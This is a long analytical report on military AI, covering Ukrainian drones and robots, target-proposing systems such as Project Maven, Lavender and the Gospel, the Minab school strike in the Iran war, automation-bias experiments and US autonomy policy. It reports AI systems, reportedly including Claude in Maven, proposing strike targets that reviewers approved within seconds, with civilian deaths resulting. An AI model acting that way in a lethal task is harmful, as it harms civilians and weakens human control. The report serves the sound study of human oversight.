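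People controlled all of these machines remotely, including the guns. As with SWORDS two decades earlier, the robots kept soldiers away from enemy fire, but people still decided whether to shoot. The attack probably did not need fewer people, because dozens of manually controlled machines needed dozens of drivers and pilots. These operators were much safer than infantry would have been.

Ground robots have been slower than drones to gain autonomy because they have to deal with ditches, mud and rubble, while drones have little to bump into. In 2025, Bondar found that Ukrainian companies had hardly begun to adapt autonomous navigation to ground vehicles. Automated aiming is further along. Ukrainian firms make small modules for it, each a chip with software and sometimes a camera, that can go into an FPV drone or a gun turret on a ground robot. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet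 but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes automated gun turrets as increasingly practical and shows one, the Sky Sentinel, which Ukraine uses for air defence.

Losing the link to the operator would matter more for a robot with a machine gun than for an FPV drone. The drone can complete only the attack its pilot has begun, because the attack destroys it. A robot that kept firing after losing contact could shoot at one person after another, when its operator had approved only the first. The simplest safeguard is to make the gun stop when the link fails, but then the enemy could disable the gun by jamming the link.

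### Delta

A commander who has to approve an attack also needs to know what is happening around the target. Ukrainian forces use software called Delta for this. Volunteers started it in 2016 as a digital map to show soldiers in the Donbas region what was in front of them. Bondar and Mande describe how it grew as soldiers asked for more. It now combines information from drones, satellites, microphones, allied intelligence and civilians, who can report Russian movements through a chatbot. Soldiers use it to tell friendly forces from enemy ones, keep their drones out of each other's way, send secure messages and watch live video that AI helps to analyse. Ukraine flies about 400 types of drone, which would be hard to coordinate without a common system. Russia is building its own version, called Svod.

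Delta can strengthen human control by giving people better information. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 could not see the wider air picture, and a shared map might have warned them. But Delta also collects the video and reports that developers need to train software. Stepanenko, an analyst quoted by Euromaidan Press, sees this as one of Ukraine's advantages over Russia.

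Bondar and Mande expect that software of this kind will soon choose targets and assign drones to them without an operator. They argue that it should then count as an autonomous weapon, even though it carries no explosive, because a pilot could fly every drone to its target by hand and still be carrying out an attack that no commander had chosen. Kakissis (2026) reported in October, in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, that Zelenskyy had warned AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

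## Software that proposes targets, from Project Maven to the Iran war

Software can shape an attack without steering a drone or aiming a gun. It can compile the list of targets and select the information a commander uses to choose among them, even if the commander approves every strike. Such a strike has a human in the loop, and under the Pentagon's definitions a person selected the target. In 2018, a year after the Pentagon started Project Maven, Merel Ekelhof predicted that autonomy would reach targeting first through intelligence work.

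### From data to strike

Target-proposing software sifts intelligence and suggests people or places to attack, leaving approval to a person. An attack that begins this way goes through five steps:

1. Data: drones, satellites, intercepted communications and old files supply records about people and places.
2. Scoring: the software compares each record with a pattern, such as the habits of known fighters, and calculates how well it matches.
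3. Proposal: the best matches go on a list, sometimes with a suggested weapon and time.
4. Review: an officer accepts or rejects each proposal, perhaps with a lawyer's advice.
5. Strike: a crew attacks the coordinates it receives.

The reviewer comes in only at the fourth step. If the software searches 100,000 records and proposes 500 targets, the reviewer can reject any of the 500 but knows nothing about the other 99,500 records. The reviewer therefore cannot tell whether a target with fewer civilians around it would have served as well.

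The reviewer's evidence comes through the same chain as the proposed target. If an old file lists a clinic as a barracks, the map label, the summary and the suggested weapon may all derive from that file and therefore agree with one another. To spot the mistake, the reviewer needs a source outside the chain, such as a recent satellite photograph, and time to look at it.

Staff officers filtered information for commanders long before computers did, and Ekelhof's F-16 pilot bombed a compound that other people had chosen. Those people could explain their choice, whereas a score built from many small characteristics is harder to question. Software can also propose targets faster than anyone can check them. But it can process more sources than any analyst, so it might catch mistakes that people miss if the military uses it to look for them.

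### Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a programme to label drone imagery, according to LexisNexis' *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core U.S. military system, memo says*. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and the software marked objects in it. Google worked on the early image recognition but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after employees protested. Palantir, an American data company, later built the Maven Smart System, which combines imagery with other intelligence.

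By 2026 Maven did much more than label pictures. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its use in Iran at a Palantir conference that March. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven merged radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a given target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, officers plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes. An officer who doubts a proposal can still check it by hand, but then loses the hours the software saves.

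The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, cited by Air Force Times. Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its figure fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software may have improved in the two years since. The figures also measure only how well it recognises objects in images, which is one part of targeting. Software can correctly identify a building and still attach the wrong owner to it.

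On 9 March 2026, in the second week of the war with Iran, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a programme of record, a status that brings stable funding. In the memo, which DefenseScoop (2026) obtained, he wrote that this would give commanders the command and control they needed "to fight and win wars". The change was due by the end of the fiscal year in September, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026).

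Bondar and Mande at CSIS want the Pentagon to regulate such software as a weapon. They also doubt that Maven can do everything the Pentagon now expects of it. They say Palantir built it for intelligence and targeting, not for planning missions or coordinating thousands of drones, and that each military service is still building its own system alongside Maven or on top of it.

### The Gospel and Lavender

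The most detailed account of how a military uses software to propose targets comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023. Israel's military used a system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to find buildings to bomb. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that the system generates targets "almost automatically", according to a summary in The Conversation. A former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory".

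Lavender, a separate system, proposed people as targets. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed Israeli intelligence officers about it for +972. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) begins with a book that the commander of the intelligence unit 8200 published under a pen name in 2021. The commander saw people as a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets.

The officers said Lavender learned from data about known militants, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 based on how many of the militants' characteristics they shared. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. The training data also included some civil defence workers, according to Fortune's summary (2024). The software may therefore have learned to treat their habits as signs of militancy, and a reviewer could not have seen this from one person's score.

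The officers said the army knew that about 10 per cent of the people Lavender marked were not militants. In the early weeks of the war, the army still gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had marked someone. One officer said people served as a "rubber stamp" and that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was a man.

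If the error rate held for the whole list, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were there by mistake. Checking a target's sex would reveal a mistake only if the person was a woman, so nearly all the wrongly marked men would stay on the list. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

An error rate of 10 per cent also depends on where the army set the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the software scored a million adults, of whom 40,000 were militants, and that it correctly marked 33,300 of them. It would then have marked 3,700 of the other 960,000 people, or about 0.4 per cent. If a lower threshold raised that figure to just 1 per cent, the list would contain 9,600 people who were not militants. Even if the extra names included no more real militants, the software would still be right about 99 per cent of civilians, yet

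9,600 / (33,300 + 9,600) ≈ 22 per cent

of the names would be wrong. (Some extra militants would also make the list, which would lower the figure slightly.)

A third program, Where's Daddy?, tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they came home, often to their families. Their location could also be out of date by the time of a strike. Abraham's sources said that bombs had sometimes hit a house after the man had left it.

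Israel's military rejected this account of the officers' role. It said the software's output was only advisory and people still made the key decisions, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover's *Israel’s lethal AI* reports that the military did not deny that Lavender existed, but described it as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

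Both accounts could be accurate, since the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did under pressure. Twenty seconds could count as an independent examination if nobody said how long one should take. The officers spoke anonymously, and Fortune could not verify their claims. The Guardian published similar findings the same week but relied on Abraham's interviews. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, later wrote that inaccurate AI-generated intelligence about militants' identity and location had informed Israeli strikes that killed scores of civilians. It was citing others' work, so this adds some support but does not settle how carefully the army reviewed its lists.

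Most definitions of meaningful human control agree that it is missing when a person approves targets within seconds and cannot find out why the software chose them. If the officers are right, the use of Lavender comes very close to this.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they had struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help within 24 hours, and 13,000 within a month. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators had to review each target was "exceedingly small".

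A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That would be the time for each review if one team checked every target in turn. With several teams working in parallel, the average is

minutes per target = 1,440 × teams / targets.

Twenty teams would have had about 29 minutes each, or about 66 minutes at the slower average rate of the first month.

These figures assume that the teams reviewed every target during the attack. Militaries prepare target lists in peacetime, so planners may have examined many of the sites weeks or years earlier. The table shows how the figures would change if 800 of the 1,000 targets had needed no further review.

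| Teams working at once | Time per target, if all 1,000 needed review that day | Time per target, if only 200 did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 6 hours |

The pace alone therefore does not prove that the reviews were careless. To judge them, one would need to know:

- How many people reviewed targets, and for how long at a stretch. Keeping 20 teams on duty round the clock takes 40 teams if they work 12-hour shifts.
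- How many targets came from lists drawn up before the war, and when someone had last checked each one against new imagery.
- How many separate reviews each target needed. If every target needed two, one after the other from the same 20 teams, each review would last about 14 minutes.
- What the reviewers could see besides the software's own summary, and how many proposals they turned down.
- How many of the 1,000 targets Maven had proposed, and how many it had only helped to plan or assign.

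The Pentagon has not published any of this. The question about old lists is especially important because early planning can give reviewers more time, but it also leaves more time for the information to go out of date.

Proposing targets quickly was not enough to win the war, and Iran was still attacking US forces in November. O'Connor cites an Axios report that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Feldstein believed that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of the strikes for military success.

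### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. Other counts differ slightly, but most include around 120 children. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were responsible.

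The school building was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base, but it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) reported that satellite images showed the watchtowers were gone and the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency still coded the building as a military target when it passed the information to Central Command. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also found that the school was on a US target list.

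According to The Decoder and Harici, an intelligence analyst recorded the change in a separate digital tool years before the strike, but that tool was not connected to the official targeting database. Because every later step in the chain draws on the same file, the officers reviewing the target could have approved it in good faith without seeing the correct information in the other system.

Semafor's sources gave roughly this explanation when they blamed people and not AI. Semafor adds that the reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. In March, officials called AI an "unlikely" cause, Gizmodo reported.

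The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof also blamed the institution. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) recalls an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and another American strike in 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. These examples show that the military can attack the wrong place without Maven. They don't show that Maven made no difference in Minab, however, since software could make such mistakes more frequent.

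Reports of ignored warnings make the reviewers seem more at fault. Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly alerted users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, people disregarded a warning on their own screens, which is an unusual form of over-reliance on computers. They may have trusted the proposal and treated the alert as a formality, especially if many other files carried the same one.

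There were also fewer people to object because, Harici reports, cuts early in Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's tenure had left Central Command's teams for preventing civilian harm severely understaffed.

Bloomberg's account in September gave AI a larger role, reporting that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry cited outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI.

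These explanations are mostly compatible. Maven could have recommended the school because the agency's file listed it as a military building, and a human planner using the same file would probably have put it on the target list too. But the software may have made it less likely that somebody would check the target again before the attack. With fewer targets and more time, a planner might have opened a recent photograph or acted on the alert, though nobody has shown that they would have.

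Scale matters as well. If one target file in 500 were as badly wrong as Minab's, a planner who attacked ten sites would probably never hit one of them. An attack on 1,000 sites would hit two on average, and the chance of avoiding them all would be

(1 − 1/500)^1000 ≈ 14 per cent.

The rate is invented, but it shows why a standard of checking that seemed adequate in a small campaign may be inadequate in a large one. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the mistakes he had studied often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI would speed up such errors if it merely copied how people already work. He also said militaries rarely ask for features that help prevent civilian deaths. Such a feature could compare new images of each site with old ones and flag a playground.

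### Who answers for the strike

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). It also holds that the military is responsible for targeting, as the title of Dataconomy's *Not our role* suggests. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the program may still have done what its designers intended. Former officials told O'Connor much the same about AI systems in the war generally. However, a program that works as designed can efficiently pass on a false label, so this would be little evidence that the design was good enough.

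Maven reportedly also ran Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. This is believable, since a supplier may not see how a military uses its model on classified networks, but it also means that Anthropic could not rule out a role. By then the company was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. A government legal brief disclosed that Maven was also using Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, against Iran (Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*).

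In October David Petraeus, a retired general who once headed Central Command, said he too believed that a human had made the final decision in Minab. He is probably right, but that person might have made it without seeing anything that could have revealed the school.

The Pentagon's own inquiry might, but the Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November 2026. A general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress, and Central Command has held it since, Egypt Independent reports. Lawmakers publicly demanded its release on 13 July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Doubt about what the missiles hit does not seem to explain the delay. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the site of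 the school, according to a July report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A UN mission has found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

Even a published report might not show what the software did. In February 2024 an American air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later sent his family a letter of condolence. But when Airwars looked into his death, a spokesperson said the military could not tell whether any specific strike had relied on machine learning. Unless the military kept better records in Iran, it cannot compare mistakes in strikes proposed by software with mistakes in strikes proposed by people.

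## Experiments on people who approve a machine's targets

The US military's records from Iraq cannot be used to work out how often people catch the software's mistakes, but researchers can measure this in experiments by planting mistakes and counting how many go unnoticed. They have mostly done this with students, civilians and cadets, and the largest study of military personnel measured something slightly different.

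### Choosing a Tomahawk

In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that an operator could redirect in flight. When a new target appeared, the operator would have to choose which of up to 128 missiles to send. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether the computer should recommend a missile.

Sixty-four students at the University of Virginia worked from a printed table of missiles and targets. In one of their two trials, circles on the table showed the computer's rating of how well each missile suited the new target. For half the students, the recommendation was wrong because the algorithm could not use a piece of intelligence that they had.

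The students decided faster with the recommendations. They mostly chose the right missile when the computer was right but made more mistakes when it was wrong. Those who got the wrong recommendation also had extra intelligence to consider, so their task may have been harder. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledged that they had not proved cause and effect, but took the recommendations out of the next prototype. In that version, the computer would work out which missiles could reach the target and leave the choice to the operator.

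Two decisions on paper are weak evidence of how often a trained operator would make mistakes. Later studies tested more people on more decisions, and some included future officers.

### Cadets with seconds to identify an aircraft

The most useful recent figures come from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets were asked to identify pictures of aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each picture. An AI or a human analyst then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries.

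When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in about 8 per cent of the easier rounds and the public in about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as sex and practice scores. These figures count only people who gave up a right answer. They leave out people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no reason to switch, though they also ended up wrong.

The practice rounds, which had no time limit, give a rough idea of how often that happened. The cadets got 77 per cent of them right and the public 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. If their first answers were equally good in the test, wrong advice would have ended in a wrong identification about this often:

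- Cadets: 23 + 8 = 31 per cent of the time.
- Public: 48 + 18 = 66 per cent of the time.

On that estimate, the cadets caught about two-thirds of the AI's mistakes and the public about one-third. Time pressure probably made the first answers worse, so the real rates may have been lower.

Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training helped the cadets do better, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also knew more about AI, were better at the task, and took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when their adviser had undergone extensive testing as when it was still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two.

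The public sample came from an earlier survey of about 9,000 adults. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used that survey to study how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. People with the least AI background had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after the AI's advice. The chance was 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and 16 per cent among those with the most. A little knowledge may therefore make people too trusting, although the figures include people who switched to correct advice, so a higher figure isn't necessarily worse. The estimate for people with the most background also rests on few respondents, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

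### When people cannot check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people deferred far more to the robot. The volunteers, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online, saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. They answered, heard the robot's opinion, answered again, and then decided whether to fire a missile.

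The robot introduced itself as fallible, and it agreed or disagreed with the volunteers at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72 per cent on first answers to 54 per cent after a disagreement. Online, it fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than random guessing.

The volunteers could not easily discover that the robot's advice was worthless, because they were unsure of their own memory and nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that the task did not resemble real military procedure and that others should repeat it with trained people.

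In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers short films of a stranger approaching soldiers they were protecting. The trainees could click a mouse to shoot. Some films carried labels like those from image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The trainees made statistically similar decisions with correct labels, wrong labels and no labels. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, and with so few people the study could have missed a moderate effect.

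The trainees could see the stranger for themselves, the cadets could see part of an aircraft, and the robot's volunteers had only a memory. The results are consistent with each other if people rely on a machine mainly when they have little other information. A medical review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also describes people deferring more as an answer becomes harder to check. An officer reviewing a proposed target from an intelligence file is probably closer to the robot's volunteers than to the Australian trainees, because the officer cannot see whether a man is a militant.

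Experts can defer too much to a machine even when they can see the evidence themselves. Another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. The participants were professionals doing their own job, so in that respect the study is a better guide to trained crews than any test on students. However, the AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, and reading mammograms differs from approving targets.

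The problem extends to modern language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which such a model swayed physicians' diagnoses even when it was wrong.

### Distrust and human error

In contrast, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, found no automation bias. The researchers built a replica of a real military targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary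 Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky cautions that this is "a single study with clear limitations".

This is the strongest evidence against assuming that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. It fits poorly with the Israeli officers' accounts of 20-second approvals for Lavender, though Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such rapid decisions were probably wrong. But the study compared how often people approved strikes and did not measure how many bad targets they caught. Someone who rejected every fifth proposal at random would seem cautious, yet the same share of the approved targets would be wrong.

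Human advisers can be just as persuasive as machines. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 US military cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets then faced a hypothetical choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. After the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study could not test whether cadets would catch an adviser's errors, but it suggests that people would still defer if a staff officer replaced the software.

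People also make serious mistakes when no machine is assisting them. For the clearer version of one set of Australian films, the researchers' statistical model implies that trainees decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but about 29 per cent of the time when the stranger had a camera. They therefore usually shot the stranger with the camera, who posed no threat. Correct labels could have helped the trainees if they had taken notice of them.

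Whether advice helps overall therefore depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose people are right 75 per cent of the time alone, 90 per cent with correct advice and 45 per cent with wrong advice. If the machine is wrong in a fraction *e* of cases, they break even when

0.90 × (1 − e) + 0.45 × e = 0.75,

which gives *e* = one-third. A machine that errs less often than that improves their average. But the average counts every mistake equally, and bombing a family home is much worse than missing a lorry.

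### A thousand proposals

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of the errors lets 70 through. If the reviewer also mistakenly rejects 5 per cent of the 900 correct targets, or 45, the approved list contains 925 targets. Of these, 7.6 per cent are wrong, compared with 10 per cent before the review.

The table shows how other kinds of review might compare. The rates are invented, because nobody has published them for a real targeting team.

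| Review | Errors caught | Wrong targets approved | Good targets rejected | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 70 | 45 | 7.6% |
| One reviewer with more time | 50% | 50 | 45 | 5.5% |
| One reviewer with independent evidence | 80% | 20 | 27 | 2.2% |
| Two independent reviewers, either of whom can reject | 51% | 49 | 88 | 5.7% |
| One very distrustful reviewer | 90% | 10 | 360 | 1.8% |

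A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If both rely on the same outdated file, the second might catch only 10 per cent of what the first missed, and 63 wrong targets would get through. The second review also takes time. If the two had to share the time one reviewer had before, and each therefore caught only 15 per cent of the errors, together they would catch about 28, slightly fewer than the original reviewer caught alone.

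Independent evidence, such as a new satellite photograph, helps most in this example because it also keeps correct targets from being rejected. The distrustful reviewer approves the fewest wrong targets but also rejects 360 correct ones. How much it matters to reject a correct target depends on the weapon. A ship's crew that rejects a real incoming missile may die, whereas a planner who rejects a real barracks can usually return to it later. Shereshevsky points out that the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them.

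An increase in the number of proposed targets can outweigh any improvement in reviewing. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might find 100 targets in a year and an AI system 50 in a day. If 10 per cent of the targets on each list were wrong and the reviewer caught 30 per cent of those errors, the reviewer would approve seven wrong targets a year from the analysts and about 1,280 from the AI system.

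Better software would reduce that number, though by less than its accuracy suggests. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people missed more errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If only 20 of the 1,000 proposals were wrong but a relaxed reviewer caught just 10 per cent of them, 18 would get through. That is far fewer than 70, but almost all of the improvement would come from the software.

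### Remedies

One possible remedy is to make people think before they see the advice, or to show it only if they ask. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overtrust. But their own volunteers answered before the robot spoke, and most still changed their answers when it disagreed. Committing to an answer first probably helps little if a person has no evidence to support it.

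Designers can also present information without recommending an action, as Cummings and Guerlain did. They drew on a study of pilots handling ice on their aircraft, who did worse with wrong advice than with none. This approach works for choosing among missiles, but it is harder to apply to software that proposes targets, because the list of targets is itself a recommendation.

Explanations have a mixed record. In the Israeli study they reduced distrust and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluations. The medical research in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* suggests that they do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. An explanation could easily have that effect if it came from the same outdated file as the target.

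A display might instead show the best evidence against each target. When Tossell and colleagues gave their cadets the opposite recommendation, 28 of the 30 who had followed the first one changed their answer again. The researchers suggest presenting competing considerations together, but they did not test whether this helps people spot mistakes.

Training may explain part of the cadets' advantage, but its effect depends on what it teaches, since the army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that a poor interface can mislead even highly trained pilots. Fatigue was also a factor in an experiment on detecting undersea threats, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, in which tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

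A military could measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes by planting some among the proposals. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes such exercises and suggests responses such as a compulsory checklist if many operators miss the same errors. The idea is untested, and planners would need a reliable way to remove each false target before a crew could attack it. But 100 planted errors would be enough to estimate a catch rate of about 30 per cent to within nine percentage points.

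## United States policy from the 2023 directive to the Autonomous Warfare Command

On 25 January 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved a new version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The department has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and the 2012 version was just over ten years old. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the new text contained "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". In 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, a Senate committee tried to spell out in law what human judgment requires, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a command for autonomous warfare.

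### What changed in 2023

The main rule still requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons also still need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Selects and engages targets without further intervention by a "human operator" | The same, but with "operator", which the glossary defines as a person |
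| Defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed bases, ships, vehicles and aircraft | Also those protecting uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and networked weapons sited away from the base they protect |
| Limits on an attack | The time the commander intended | The time, the geographic area and other conditions the commander intended |
| Lost radio link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle or aircraft must not select new targets | No separate rule |
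| Military reviewer | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Vice chairman |
| AI | No AI principles | Five AI principles, which the Pentagon adopted in 2020 |

Dropping the word "human" made no practical difference. The missing rule on lost links probably makes little difference either, because a weapon that chose its own targets after losing its link would no longer fit the definition of semi-autonomous. A weapon designed to do that would need the senior review.

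The limit on area matters more, because a munition that searches more ground is more likely to hit the wrong thing. Human Rights Watch, which disliked most of the directive, called the limit a positive development. But the Pentagon again set no figures, so a commander could intend a munition to search a very large area.

The AI principles require systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last is the most demanding for a weapon, because the Department of Defense defines it to include the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. Nobody can deactivate a munition that has no radio link, so it could satisfy the principle only by detecting its own error and aborting the attack.

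The directive also covers software that changes after approval. Testers must show that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms, which would help them fix errors. A weapon that has passed the senior review needs another one if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures become "substantially" different. The Pentagon did not say how much retraining counts as substantial, which matters to a team that updates its software every month.

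### Four questions and a working group

Paul Scharre had complained that officials did not know how to start a review under the 2012 directive. The new one includes a flow chart with four questions:

- Has a previous review already covered this weapon, or will the military use it only as a semi-autonomous one?
- Does it protect crewed vehicles or bases from urgent or overwhelming attacks, under an operator's supervision and against equipment only?
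- Does it protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again under supervision and against equipment only?
- Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment?

If the answer to any of these is yes, the weapon goes through the Pentagon's ordinary process for developing and buying weapons. If every answer is no, three senior officials must review and approve the weapon before anyone may develop or field it. A new working group of policy, legal, technical and military staff advises them and can tell the services whether a weapon needs the review.

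Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the 2023 directive was meant as "a green light to commanders and project managers", who now knew what they had to do. Horowitz said that it did not prohibit any particular weapon. The directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

The new exemption for uncrewed vehicles worried Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University. A robot dog carrying supplies, for example, might have an automatic gun to protect itself. In enemy territory, almost any shot could count as self-defence. If the robot wandered near a tank formation, it could open fire without senior officials having approved its design, provided that an operator was supervising and the gun targeted only equipment. But Kallenborn pointed out that tanks usually have people inside. The 2012 directive had left it unclear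 whether piloted aircraft counted as equipment, and the word "materiel" in the new text does not resolve this.

The exemption for networked defences says only that the weapon may be somewhere other than the base it protects. Breaking Defense took it to mean that the weapon could also keep firing if the network failed and its distant supervisor could no longer see what was happening. But the glossary requires that an operator be able to step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", so a weapon that has lost its operator arguably no longer qualifies. The directive does not say that such a weapon must stop, however, and stopping would leave the base undefended while an enemy was jamming the network.

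### Human Rights Watch against the new wording

Human Rights Watch compared the two versions of the directive word by word, and an unnamed Pentagon official answered some of its complaints at a briefing on 30 January 2023.

One complaint was about the definition of "unintended engagements", the accidents that the directive is meant to prevent. The 2012 directive defined them as uses of force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. The 2023 version replaced "resulting in damage to" with "against". Human Rights Watch feared that the Pentagon would now watch for weapons that chose the wrong target and ignore those that hit the right one but wrecked something civilians depended on. The official replied that the aim was to broaden the definition. The fear seems overstated, because the new definition still includes unacceptable collateral damage.

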